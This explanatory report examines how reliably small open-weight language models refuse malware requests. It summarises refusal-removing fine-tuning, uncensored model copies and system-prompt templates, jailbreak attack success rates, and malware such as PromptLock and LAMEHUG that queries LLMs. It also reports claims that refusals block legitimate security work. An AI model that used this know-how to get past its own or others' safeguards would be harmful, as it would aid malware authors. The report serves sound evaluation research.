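# How reliably small and mid-sized open-weight language models refuse requests for malware and exploitable security information, across languages

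## Small open-weight models, who runs them, and when their refusals hold

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it. "Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters, and "mid-sized" means about 10 to 35 billion. Models of both sizes can run on a good laptop or a single graphics card.

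Most developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, including requests for malware, which is software written to spy on, harm or extort a computer's owner. The best-known kind is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A refusal is one of several protections when a company runs the model on its own servers, but it is often the only one when a person runs the model at home.

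### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model by first training a base model on a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a question may produce an answer or more questions. Developers then use instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, to make the model do what people ask. During or after this stage, they add refusal training, in which they give the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them.

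The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. The download contains no list of forbidden topics and no separate program that checks requests. WYSU (2026) compared weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. The comparison is fair because refusals depend on how the weights are set, and anyone who has the model can change them.

Learning to follow instructions can make a model more dangerous if it has learned little about refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. The base version of Mistral 7B, a small French model, scored 0.31, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64 before any tampering. The researchers think the base model scored lower mainly because it was bad at following instructions.

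A system prompt is text that the operator (whoever runs the model) places before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only the company's products. The model reads it as part of its input. Unlike training, a system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and it works only to the extent that training has taught the model to follow it.

Quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters at lower precision, helps these models run on ordinary machines. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. At 4 bits each, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model with roughly 20 billion parameters, is a download of about 14 gigabytes. Rounding changes the parameters slightly, so a quantised copy may not refuse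 exactly the same requests as the original.

People run models locally because it is cheap, keeps private documents on the premises, and lets them adapt the model to a particular job. Some security professionals also do so because the big commercial models sometimes refuse their legitimate work.

### Three settings, and what binds the user in each

Whether a safeguard binds anyone depends on who controls the computer that runs the model.

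In a hosted service, a company runs the model and people reach it over the internet. The company writes the system prompt and can screen requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts. If the model turns out to be too dangerous, the company can restrict or withdraw it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) contrasts this with the position of open-weight developers, who can do neither. Companies also host open-weight models, and their customers are then subject to the same controls as those of any other hosted service.

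A user who runs a private copy of a model is also its operator. They can write or delete the system prompt, and they can add or turn off a guard model (a second model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe). Nobody else sees the logs. The trained refusal is the only safeguard that comes with the download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that once the models are released, a determined attacker could retrain them to get past their refusals, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns that some businesses building on the models will have to add their own safeguards if they want the level of protection OpenAI's hosted products have.

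The third setting is an altered copy of the model, whose parameters someone has changed so that it stops refusing. Users may make this change themselves, but they usually do not need to, because altered copies are as easy to download as the originals.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Private copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Present | Present until the user alters or replaces the model | Mostly or wholly gone |
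| System prompt | Operator sets it | User sets it | User sets it |
| Screening of requests and answers | Operator can impose it | Only if the user installs it | Only if the user installs it |
| Logs and account bans | Operator can impose them | None | None |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible | Impossible after download | Impossible after download |

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is about right for users willing to alter the model or download an altered one, but too strong for everyone else. Someone who downloads an ordinary Llama model and asks it for ransomware still has to get past its training to refuse, and many people won't try anything beyond asking.

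Many deployments mix the first two settings. A clinic or a software firm may download a small model and offer it to its staff or customers. The firm then holds a private copy, while its users are in the position of a service's customers. Any system prompt or screening the firm adds will restrict those users, but not the firm itself. Added safeguards help most here. They help very little on a laptop whose owner wants malware, because the owner can remove them.

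### How far refusal survives alteration

The broadest test so far comes from Hossain and colleagues, a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. They applied nine kinds of alteration to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and alteration, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. That limit matters because a model that loses its competence along with its refusals is not much use to an attacker.

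All 21 models scored above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale in their worst cases. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences, the worst cases scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models also scored high in a preliminary test, with the mid-sized Qwen3-32B reaching 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reaching 0.93.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as "the most popular" open-weight models. This is a little loose, since five are versions of a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and several more are base models. The hardened versions are arguably the more interesting part of the sample because they show what current defences can do. The most resistant of them lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardening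 also reduced its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering to about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. The team also applied seven published defences to three models itself, and none withstood the full set of alterations while leaving the model's abilities intact.

These results are worst cases by design. They show what a capable and patient person can get out of a model, which is more than a casual attempt would yield. Each score is an average of graded answers, so 0.86 does not mean that the model answered 86% of requests. Two of the nine alterations used only harmless training data, as a business might to adapt a model to its own field. These also raised the harmfulness scores with little loss of ability, so a firm could weaken its model's refusals without noticing.

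Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet, compared downloadable copies of models. For its benchmark, it put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models and scored how consistently each one refused, giving more weight to graver subjects. A score of 100 is the safest, the reverse of the Waterloo scale. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and around 3 in an altered version. All the models of this altered type failed.

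The requests concerned terrorism, so the 97 doesn't show how often the same model refuses to write malware. The fall to 3 probably carries over to malware requests, because this sort of alteration, as CBS News explained it, makes a model stop refusing requests in general, "good and bad". The benchmark records only whether the model handed over what the tester asked for, not whether a person could act on the answers.

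Many altered copies are available, though nobody has a firm count. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a stricter method and found far fewer. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for likely candidates, used a language model to sort the 17,727 results, and identified 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards. About two thirds of these, 8,164, were compressed copies of other models, and only 3,471 were original altered models. The number of distinct altered models is therefore far smaller than either total. The compressed copies still matter because compression lets altered models run on cheap machines. The researchers also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that build in, recommend or default to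 an uncensored model.

Hugging Face disputes that altered models are necessarily harmful. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that a refusal can block helpful uses as well as harmful ones. That is a reasonable explanation of why people download altered copies, but it does not change how those copies respond to requests for ransomware.

### Who runs these models

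Private use is hard to observe. The best view of it comes from machines whose owners have left them open to the internet, perhaps often by mistake. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using language models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

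SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the two companies recorded 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at about 23,000 machines. Some of the rest may be home computers counted more than once because their internet address changed between scans.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families on these hosts, in that order, however the researchers weighted the data. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, present on 26% of hosts, with the two smaller size bands close behind. Of the storage formats the researchers observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. The typical model was therefore quantised and either small or at the lower end of mid-sized. A laboratory that measures refusal in the 16-bit original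 is testing a slightly different model from the one most of these hosts had loaded.

A stranger who finds an open host can use the owner's private copy of a model. No company watches for abuse, and the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the hosts (48%) also advertised that their models could call other software, so those models might act on a harmful request as well as answer it in text.

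The researchers could also read the system prompts, which contain the owners' instructions, for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. That is a little under 2% of all the models they observed, but the prompts for the other three quarters are unknown. SentinelLABS gives a narrower count of 201 hosts whose system prompts followed a standard "uncensored" template that removes safety limits. This is about one host in 870, which SentinelLABS calls a lower bound.

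The scan shows that many small models run outside any provider's control, and that a minority of owners have deliberately told theirs to be permissive. Neither figure measures refusal. A system prompt that orders a model to drop its limits does not change its parameters, and the study did not test whether the models obeyed. The scan also did not record what people asked the models to do. It does not cover owners who keep their machines properly closed, and they may well behave differently.

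### Malware that calls an open-weight model

Criminals have an obvious motive to prefer models that no company supervises. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes a clear rise in their interest in open models and predicts that the more capable ransomware groups will run their own. The same analysts warn that outsiders know very little about how attackers use language models, and that it is easy to read too much into a handful of cases, two of which are cited repeatedly.

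In August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found samples of an unfamiliar program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running through Ollama, to write parts of its malicious code as it ran. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, while noting that nobody had seen it in a real attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies it as a research prototype by the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues. In an update of 3 September, ESET (2025) accepted that PromptLock was a proof of concept but stood by the description "first known".

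PromptLock is therefore not evidence of criminal demand, but it does show why an attacker might choose an open-weight model. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ransomware 3.0* that they did not test commercial cloud models because providers block ransomware-related requests and may suspend the account, whereas anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and use it without relying on anyone else.

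The team ran the prototype with gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. On the task of extracting the contents of sensitive files, the larger model succeeded in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of computer under attack, mainly because it kept refusing. The smaller model succeeded in 90% to 100%. These results are too limited to show that smaller models refuse less in general. They cover two models from one developer, with ten runs for each type of computer, and they measure success at a task that could also fail for reasons other than refusal. The researchers had also worded their requests to look legitimate, so the experiment does not show how often gpt-oss-20b would refuse a plain request for ransomware.

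The second case is a real attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry and carried a program the team named LAMEHUG. The program gathered information about the system, searched for documents and sent them out, using a language model to turn written descriptions into commands. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (SSSCIP, 2025), published by the Ukrainian agency that oversees the team, links the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by the Russian special services. Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat intelligence work, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, was the first her team had seen querying a language model in live operations.

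LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight coding model from Alibaba. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' tools, records that the malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online interface. The case therefore belongs to the first setting, because someone other than the attackers was operating the model and could in principle have screened the requests or cut off access. Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence group, discussing the malware in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), worried about hackers who download open models and turn down the guardrails. That is a sensible concern, but the LAMEHUG attackers used a hosted model instead of downloading one.

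LAMEHUG shows that there is demand, at least from one well-resourced group and for one modest job, but it provides almost no evidence about refusal. According to MITRE, the program sent a model prompts for one-line Windows commands that collect system information and documents from certain folders. A system administrator might ask for much the same, so a model that refused every explicit request for malware could still have answered.

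The NYU researchers and LAMEHUG's creators both used models as their developers had released them. This is one reason to measure how released models refuse, even though a determined person can remove the refusals. From here on, "refusal rate" means the rate for a model in that released state, used by someone who downloads it and doesn't change its parameters. For a copy that someone has altered to stop refusing, it is safest to assume a rate near zero. For a copy that a business has retrained for some harmless purpose, the published rate may be too high, and only a new test of that copy would show whether it is.

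## How refusal of malware and security requests is measured

To measure a refusal rate, researchers choose a set of harmful prompts, fix the exact model and its settings, collect and label its answers, and calculate the rate with a margin of error. Their choices can change the result substantially, so two studies may publish very different rates for the same model even if neither contains an error.

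### Choosing the prompts

A refusal test should use only prompts that a model ought to refuse, but some studies include harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that some asked for things like tips on using dating apps. Ten of the prompts were about political activity, but only one of those clearly asked for something that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Counting answers to harmless prompts as failures makes a model look less safe than it is.

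Requests about malware also come in two kinds. In a code request, the user asks for working malicious software, such as a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types. In a knowledge request, the user asks for harmful security information in words, such as an explanation of how keyloggers avoid detection. The difference matters because the user may be able to run the code as it is, but would still have to turn an explanation into an attack.

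Models appear to refuse requests for harmful information more often than matching requests for code. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, mention their own tests of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all the information requests but fewer of the code requests. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests are unpublished, so nobody else can check them yet, but a gap near the top of that range would make an average refusal rate over both kinds of request very misleading.

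The arithmetic is simple. If a share *w* of the prompts are code requests, the overall refusal rate is

*w* × (refusal rate for code) + (1 − *w*) × (refusal rate for knowledge).

A hypothetical model that refuses 45% of code requests and 95% of knowledge requests would have an overall refusal rate of 90% if one prompt in ten asked for code, and 50% if nine in ten did. On an even mixture it would score 70%, as would a model with the two rates reversed. Readers can't tell which of these two models a study tested unless it reports the rates for code and knowledge requests separately.

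### Sorting prompts into code and knowledge

Many published collections mix requests for code with requests for knowledge without labeling them. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, built a prompt bank that separates the two. They took 6,675 prompts from eight collections and had five language models from different companies sort each one as code or knowledge, with three votes deciding the label. The bank has 4,748 code requests, 1,923 knowledge requests and four prompts without a majority. The models didn't answer the prompts or label any answers to them, so the bank contains no refusal rates.

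Judges agree on some prompts by luck alone, especially when most prompts are of one kind. Fleiss' kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the prompt bank, pairs of judges agreed about 90.4% of the time and would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.767, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale. Young and Moody calculated it from the 6,552 prompts that all five judges had labelled.

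Kappa can be low even when judges agree on almost every label, if nearly all the items fall into one category. All 473 prompts from RMCBench were classified as code requests, and pairs of judges agreed on 97.5% of the labels, but kappa was slightly below zero because chance agreement was just as high. This can also happen when two judges label the answers of a model that refuses almost everything. In such cases a low kappa does not prove that the labelling was careless, so a study should report the raw agreement as well.

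Young and Moody had already sorted 3,133 of these prompts with a panel of five commercial models, and they replaced all five for the larger bank. The new panel gave the same label to 94.45% of the shared prompts. Of the 174 prompts with different labels, 98 had received no verdict from the old panel, and only 72 switched from one kind to the other. This is good evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on one particular set of judges.

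The comparison between the two panels is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds. The shared prompts come from only four of the eight collections, and both panels classified every prompt in two of those four as a code request. Three of the new judges come from companies that also had a model on the old panel. Both panels followed identical instructions, and there are no human labels to compare theirs with.

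The bank's two categories are also broader than their names suggest. The instructions counted any harmful information in words as knowledge and listed insider trading as an example, so some of the knowledge requests have nothing to do with computer security. About a fifth of the code requests come from Scam2Prompt, a collection of prompts that look like ordinary programming tasks and never state a harmful purpose, so answering one is a different failure from writing ransomware on request.

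### Why rates from different collections cannot be ranked

Young and Moody's review covers thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts published from 2023 to 2025, and they vary widely. They range in size from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some researchers wrote their prompts by hand, others had a language model generate them, and one team worked partly from malicious code on GitHub. Most collections request code in a single prompt, but MOCHA spreads the request over a conversation, and RedCode and JAWS-Bench give the task to an agent, a model that can run programs and work with files. Some prompts state their purpose openly, and others disguise it. Researchers also used different methods to judge whether an attack had succeeded, from reading the answers to scanning the resulting code for viruses.

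None of the thirteen collections reports an agreement statistic such as kappa for its refusal labels. The MalwareBench paper reports comparing its judges with 300 expert-labelled answers and finding about 80% agreement for the best one, so Young and Moody are a little harsh in adding that no collection has human labels for checking a judge model. Their broader complaint is fair, because for most of these collections readers cannot tell how often a second judge would have labelled an answer differently.

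Comparing refusal rates from two of the collections, AdvBench and RMCBench, is misleading because the studies used different kinds of request and tested different sets of models. In 2023, models with safety training refused nearly all the plain prompts in AdvBench. A year later, eleven models refused only 28.71% of the prompts in RMCBench, but this doesn't show that models had become less safe. About three quarters of AdvBench's 520 prompts are knowledge requests by the prompt bank's count, whereas all of RMCBench's are code requests. The RMCBench figure is also an average of two quite different results: 40.36% for prompts that describe the malware in words, and 11.52% for prompts that supply some code to work on.

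A ranking of models makes sense only if they answered the same prompts under the same conditions and their answers were labelled by the same method. Even then, the ranking applies only to that type of prompt.

### Fixing the model and collecting answers

Identifying what a study tested requires the exact model version, any quantisation, the system prompt, the maximum answer length, and the chat template (the fixed markers for where the user's words begin and end). Larsen (2025) gives a full list of such settings in *The Instability of Safety*. He ran four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with no system prompt and their default templates, and cut each answer off at 512 tokens (word fragments). A short limit saves time, but it could hide compliance that follows a long warning.

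Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each next fragment of text. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely fragment. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks others, and a number called the random seed determines which. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, though in theory they should not. Larsen ran each prompt five times at that setting and got five identical answers for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. He suspects the variation comes from tiny differences in how graphics cards round their calculations.

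Researchers often use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of running them themselves, and the service may reject some prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was one of the judges in the prompt bank. The service hosting it rejected 123 prompts every time Young and Moody sent them, which they attribute to the host's content filter. They lost only a few labels, but in a study of refusal, the same filter would have made the model appear to refuse more often than a downloaded copy does.

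### Labelling the answers

Each answer then needs a label, and the two basic ones are refusal and compliance. An answer counts as compliance if it has substantive content that advances the harmful request, even if it comes with a warning. Answers that are incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language are neither, and need a third label for unclear output, as in SomaliBench, a test of refusal in Somali. Larsen instead uses his third label, "partial", for hedged answers that give limited information.

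People can label a few hundred answers by hand, but studies as large as Larsen's, which had 70,080, use a judge model. The choice of judge affects the result. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers from two of his models. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.62. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labelled an answer as a refusal and the Claude judge labelled it as partial. The refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 83.1% with one judge and 79.3% with the other.

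Two judge models can agree and both be wrong, so some researchers also check a judge against people. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 paper on how models produce refusals, human raters agreed with one another on 90.3% of refusal labels. The main judge, the guard model Llama Guard 3, matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers, about as often as the raters matched each other. But in all five of its errors, it flagged an answer as compliant that both raters considered safe.

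One-sided errors like these do the most damage when compliance is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a study should expect to measure:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × (true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model complies with 4% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured compliance rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.05 × 96%, or 8.4%. That is more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are harmless.

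A judge can also be equally accurate for two models and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where both models comply half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The judge overcounts compliance for one model and undercounts it for the other, so they appear to comply 60% and 46% of the time. They recommend checking the judge separately for each model, and a multilingual study has the same reason to check it for each language.

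### Calculating rates and uncertainty

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 harmful prompts in English, then the same prompts in another language. The counts below are invented.

| | Refuses in the other language | Complies in the other language | Unclear in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in English | 68 | 8 | 20 | 96 |
| Complies in English | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

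Of 100 prompts, the model refuses 96 in English and 70 in the other language, a gap of 26 points. Compliance rises by only 6 points, from 4 to 10. The other 20 points are unclear answers, which may show that the model is bad at the language but give an attacker little help. Excluding them would raise the second refusal rate to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and shrink the gap to 8.5 points. A study should therefore publish the counts of refusals, compliant answers and unclear answers.

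How much worse one model scores than another can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 prompts on safety and security subjects to several models, 100 times each at temperature 0. Google's small Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 1.3%, about a fourfold difference. When Broadwater also counted answers that failed to refuse but weren't labelled harmful, Gemma's failure rate was eleven times gpt-oss-20b's. Adding gibberish, which gpt-oss-20b produced 6.1% of the time, reduced the ratio to two and a half.

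Any such rate is estimated from a limited sample of prompts. If a model refuses 96 of 100 prompts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its refusal rate is roughly 90% to 98%. A model that refused all 100 could still have a true compliance rate of about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations produce wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. A sample of 100 prompts is not unusually small for this kind of evaluation.

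When the same prompts appear in both languages, the researcher can do better than comparing two separate intervals. A paired interval is based on how each individual prompt's result changed. If *b* prompts changed in one direction and *c* in the other, out of *n*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

In the table, 28 prompts were no longer refused in the other language, and 2 were newly refused. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which puts the refusal gap between about 17 and 35 points. For compliance, 8 prompts changed one way and 2 the other, and the interval runs from about 0 to 12 points. Broadwater gets a paired interval with the bootstrap instead, which draws thousands of new samples from the original prompts, keeping each prompt's results together, and records how much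 the difference varies.

McNemar's test checks only whether the change could be due to chance. It ignores the prompts whose result stayed the same. If language made no difference, each remaining prompt would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would then occur less than once in a million times, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. The researcher therefore has very strong evidence that refusal falls, but fairly weak evidence that compliance rises.

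The totals alone are not enough to run this test. If the model had also complied in the other language with all four prompts it answered in English, the totals could have been the same, but the compliance split would have been 6 to 0, which has a probability of about 3%. Readers can't run the test on studies that publish only the two rates.

### Average refusal and consistency over repeated tries

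A person with a private copy of a model can repeat a request as often as they like, but an average refusal rate doesn't show how much repeating it helps. Two models can both refuse 95% of the time and respond differently to retries. If the first refuses each try independently with probability 0.95, whatever the prompt, the chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so ten tries yield at least one answer about 40% of the time. If the second always answers 5% of prompts and never answers the rest, the share it answers stays at 5% however many times the person retries.

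Larsen's study gives the most direct evidence of where real small models fall between these extremes. He ran 876 harmful prompts from two general collections 20 times on each model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once. Qwen 3 8B had the highest average refusal rate, at 92.5%, yet 27.7% of its prompts changed label. Gemma 3 12B refused least often, at 78.5%, but was the most consistent, with 18.4% of prompts changing label.

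Some of this instability comes from the labelling. The average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when he counted them as compliances. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 prompts at temperature 0, but the Claude judge labelled those answers inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. Instability also varied by subject. Of the 118 prompts that Larsen classed as hacking, 22% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, compared with 89% of requests involving copyright. His overall averages are therefore only a rough guide to malware.

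Larsen's figures suggest that compliance is concentrated in a minority of prompts. Four models and 876 prompts make 3,504 combinations, and only 454 of them (13%) produced a fully compliant answer in any of the 20 tries. About 6% of all answers were compliant, so if each model had been equally likely to comply with every prompt, about two thirds of the combinations would have produced at least one compliant answer. Retrying helps with the 454 combinations, and for half of them Larsen estimated that two or fewer tries were needed.

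Temperature affects the consistency of a model's answers more than the average rate of harmful ones. In Larsen's tests, the share of prompts that changed label between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models. The chance of a harmful answer on a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which grows quickly once *p* is even slightly above zero. Higher temperatures raised *p* slightly above zero for many prompts and lowered it for others, so the average hardly changed.

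For this reason, a success rate over many tries can't be compared with a rate for one try. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a well-known comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 tries per prompt and another scored 31% with one.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten safe answers. A study that counts any flagged answer as a successful attack would then record a false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They suggest collecting several flagged answers for a prompt before counting it as a success.

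How many times each prompt should be repeated depends on what the study measures. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and ten answers did so for 97.8%. Occasional mislabelled prompts do not necessarily bias the average refusal rate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A researcher who wants only that average will usually gain more from adding new prompts than from repeating old ones. Broadwater collected 9,000 answers from each model at temperature 0, enough to describe its behaviour on his 90 prompts very precisely, but conclusions about other prompts still carry the uncertainty of a sample of 90.

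## How often small models refuse a plain request

In a plain request, the user asks in English for something harmful, without giving a story or a professional reason. These are the easiest harmful requests for a model to recognise, and most people who want malware will probably start with one. In the most extensive test so far, some small models gave a harmful answer to one question in ten and others to three in four, and size explained little of the difference.

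### A test of 59 small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked 59 instruction-tuned open-weight models the same 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. The models came from 15 families and had between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. The researchers ran each experiment five times with random sampling switched off, used each model's default chat template and stopped answers at 512 tokens.

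The team asked each question in 12 ways, directly and with 11 different jailbreaks, which reword or add to a request to keep the model from refusing it. A classifier then labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share labelled unsafe. Gibberish also counts as safe, so a model with an attack success rate of 30% may well refuse fewer than 70% of the questions.

On plain questions, 22 of the 59 models (37.3%) had an attack success rate above 50%. Two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 10%. MobileLLaMA, with 1.4 billion parameters, was among the worst, at 77%.

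Wang and colleagues divide the families into two groups. The more robust group contains the Llama 3.2, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and MiniCPM models and a small DeepSeek model. They describe this group as having rates below 30% on plain questions, and the other nine families as having rates above 50%. Some models fall outside these ranges. Fox-1, the only model from its family, is in the less robust group but scored 24%. In the more robust group, the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 scored 53%, although the 0.5 and 4 billion versions both scored 11%. A model's family is a fair first guide to how it will behave, but it can be badly misleading for a particular version.

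The 37.3% is a share of the models tested, not of the models people use. Six of the 22 worst performers are versions of one model, TinyLlama. SentinelLABS and Censys found the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families most often on exposed computers, and all three are in the stronger group here. Someone who downloads a popular small model will probably get one that refuses most plain requests.

Small differences between models mean little in this test. If a model gives harmful answers to 14 of 70 questions, its rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 31%. Running the same questions five times does not narrow that interval.

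### Why another team measured much lower rates

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, had already asked 13 small models and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters plain harmful questions. They took the questions from five public collections and also turned off random sampling. Many of the models appear in the later study, and most of those look far safer in the earlier one.

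| Model | Attack success rate, Wang and colleagues | Attack success rate, Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14% | 1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 14% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 5% |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 16% | 14% |
| MiniCPM 1B | 23% | 15% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 64% | 21% |
| MobileLLaMA 1.4B | 77% | 31% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 47% to 73% (seven versions) | 64% |

The choice of questions probably does not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues' categories do include legal opinions, health advice and political lobbying, which many developers never trained their models to refuse. But one of the earlier team's collections covers much the same forbidden subjects, and Llama 3.2 3B scored only 6% on it. Wang and colleagues also tried plain requests from two of the same collections, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and report that the pattern across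 models closely matched the one from their own 70 questions.

The judge is therefore the more likely explanation. Yi and colleagues used the guard model Llama Guard 3, while Wang and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, a well-known set of safety tests. Neither team seems to have labelled the same answers with both, so this remains a guess. Both teams found largely the same models to be weak, but they disagree about whether a good small model fails on one plain request in five or one in fifty, which is a large difference for a business choosing a model.

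### Requests for malware

Malware ranked eighth among the 14 categories in the 59-model study, with an average attack success rate of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for questions about government decisions and 17.5% for health advice. These averages combine all 12 ways of asking, so 40.9% is not the rate for plain malware requests, which is presumably lower for the better models.

The 95% interval for malware runs from 38.3% to 43.5%, the narrowest of any category. It is narrow because the five malware questions happened to have similar success rates, which is easily possible with so few questions. The interval doesn't show how models would respond to the many other malware requests a person might make.

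A larger set of prompts shows that the type of malware matters. For *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 prompts about harmful software, 155 of them on malware, and gave them to 70 open and closed models. They sorted the answers into refusals, harmless replies, harmful answers with a warning and harmful answers without one. For malware, refusals and harmful answers with a warning were the most common results.

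Models gave harmful answers without a warning to nearly half of the prompts about remote access trojans, which let an attacker control someone else's computer. Prompts about botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and phishing also drew many such answers. For most other types of malware, the share was between 10% and 20%, and ransomware had the lowest share. The researchers suggest that models answer requests for remote access tools because these tools have many legitimate uses, such as technical support, even though the prompts described an illicit one.

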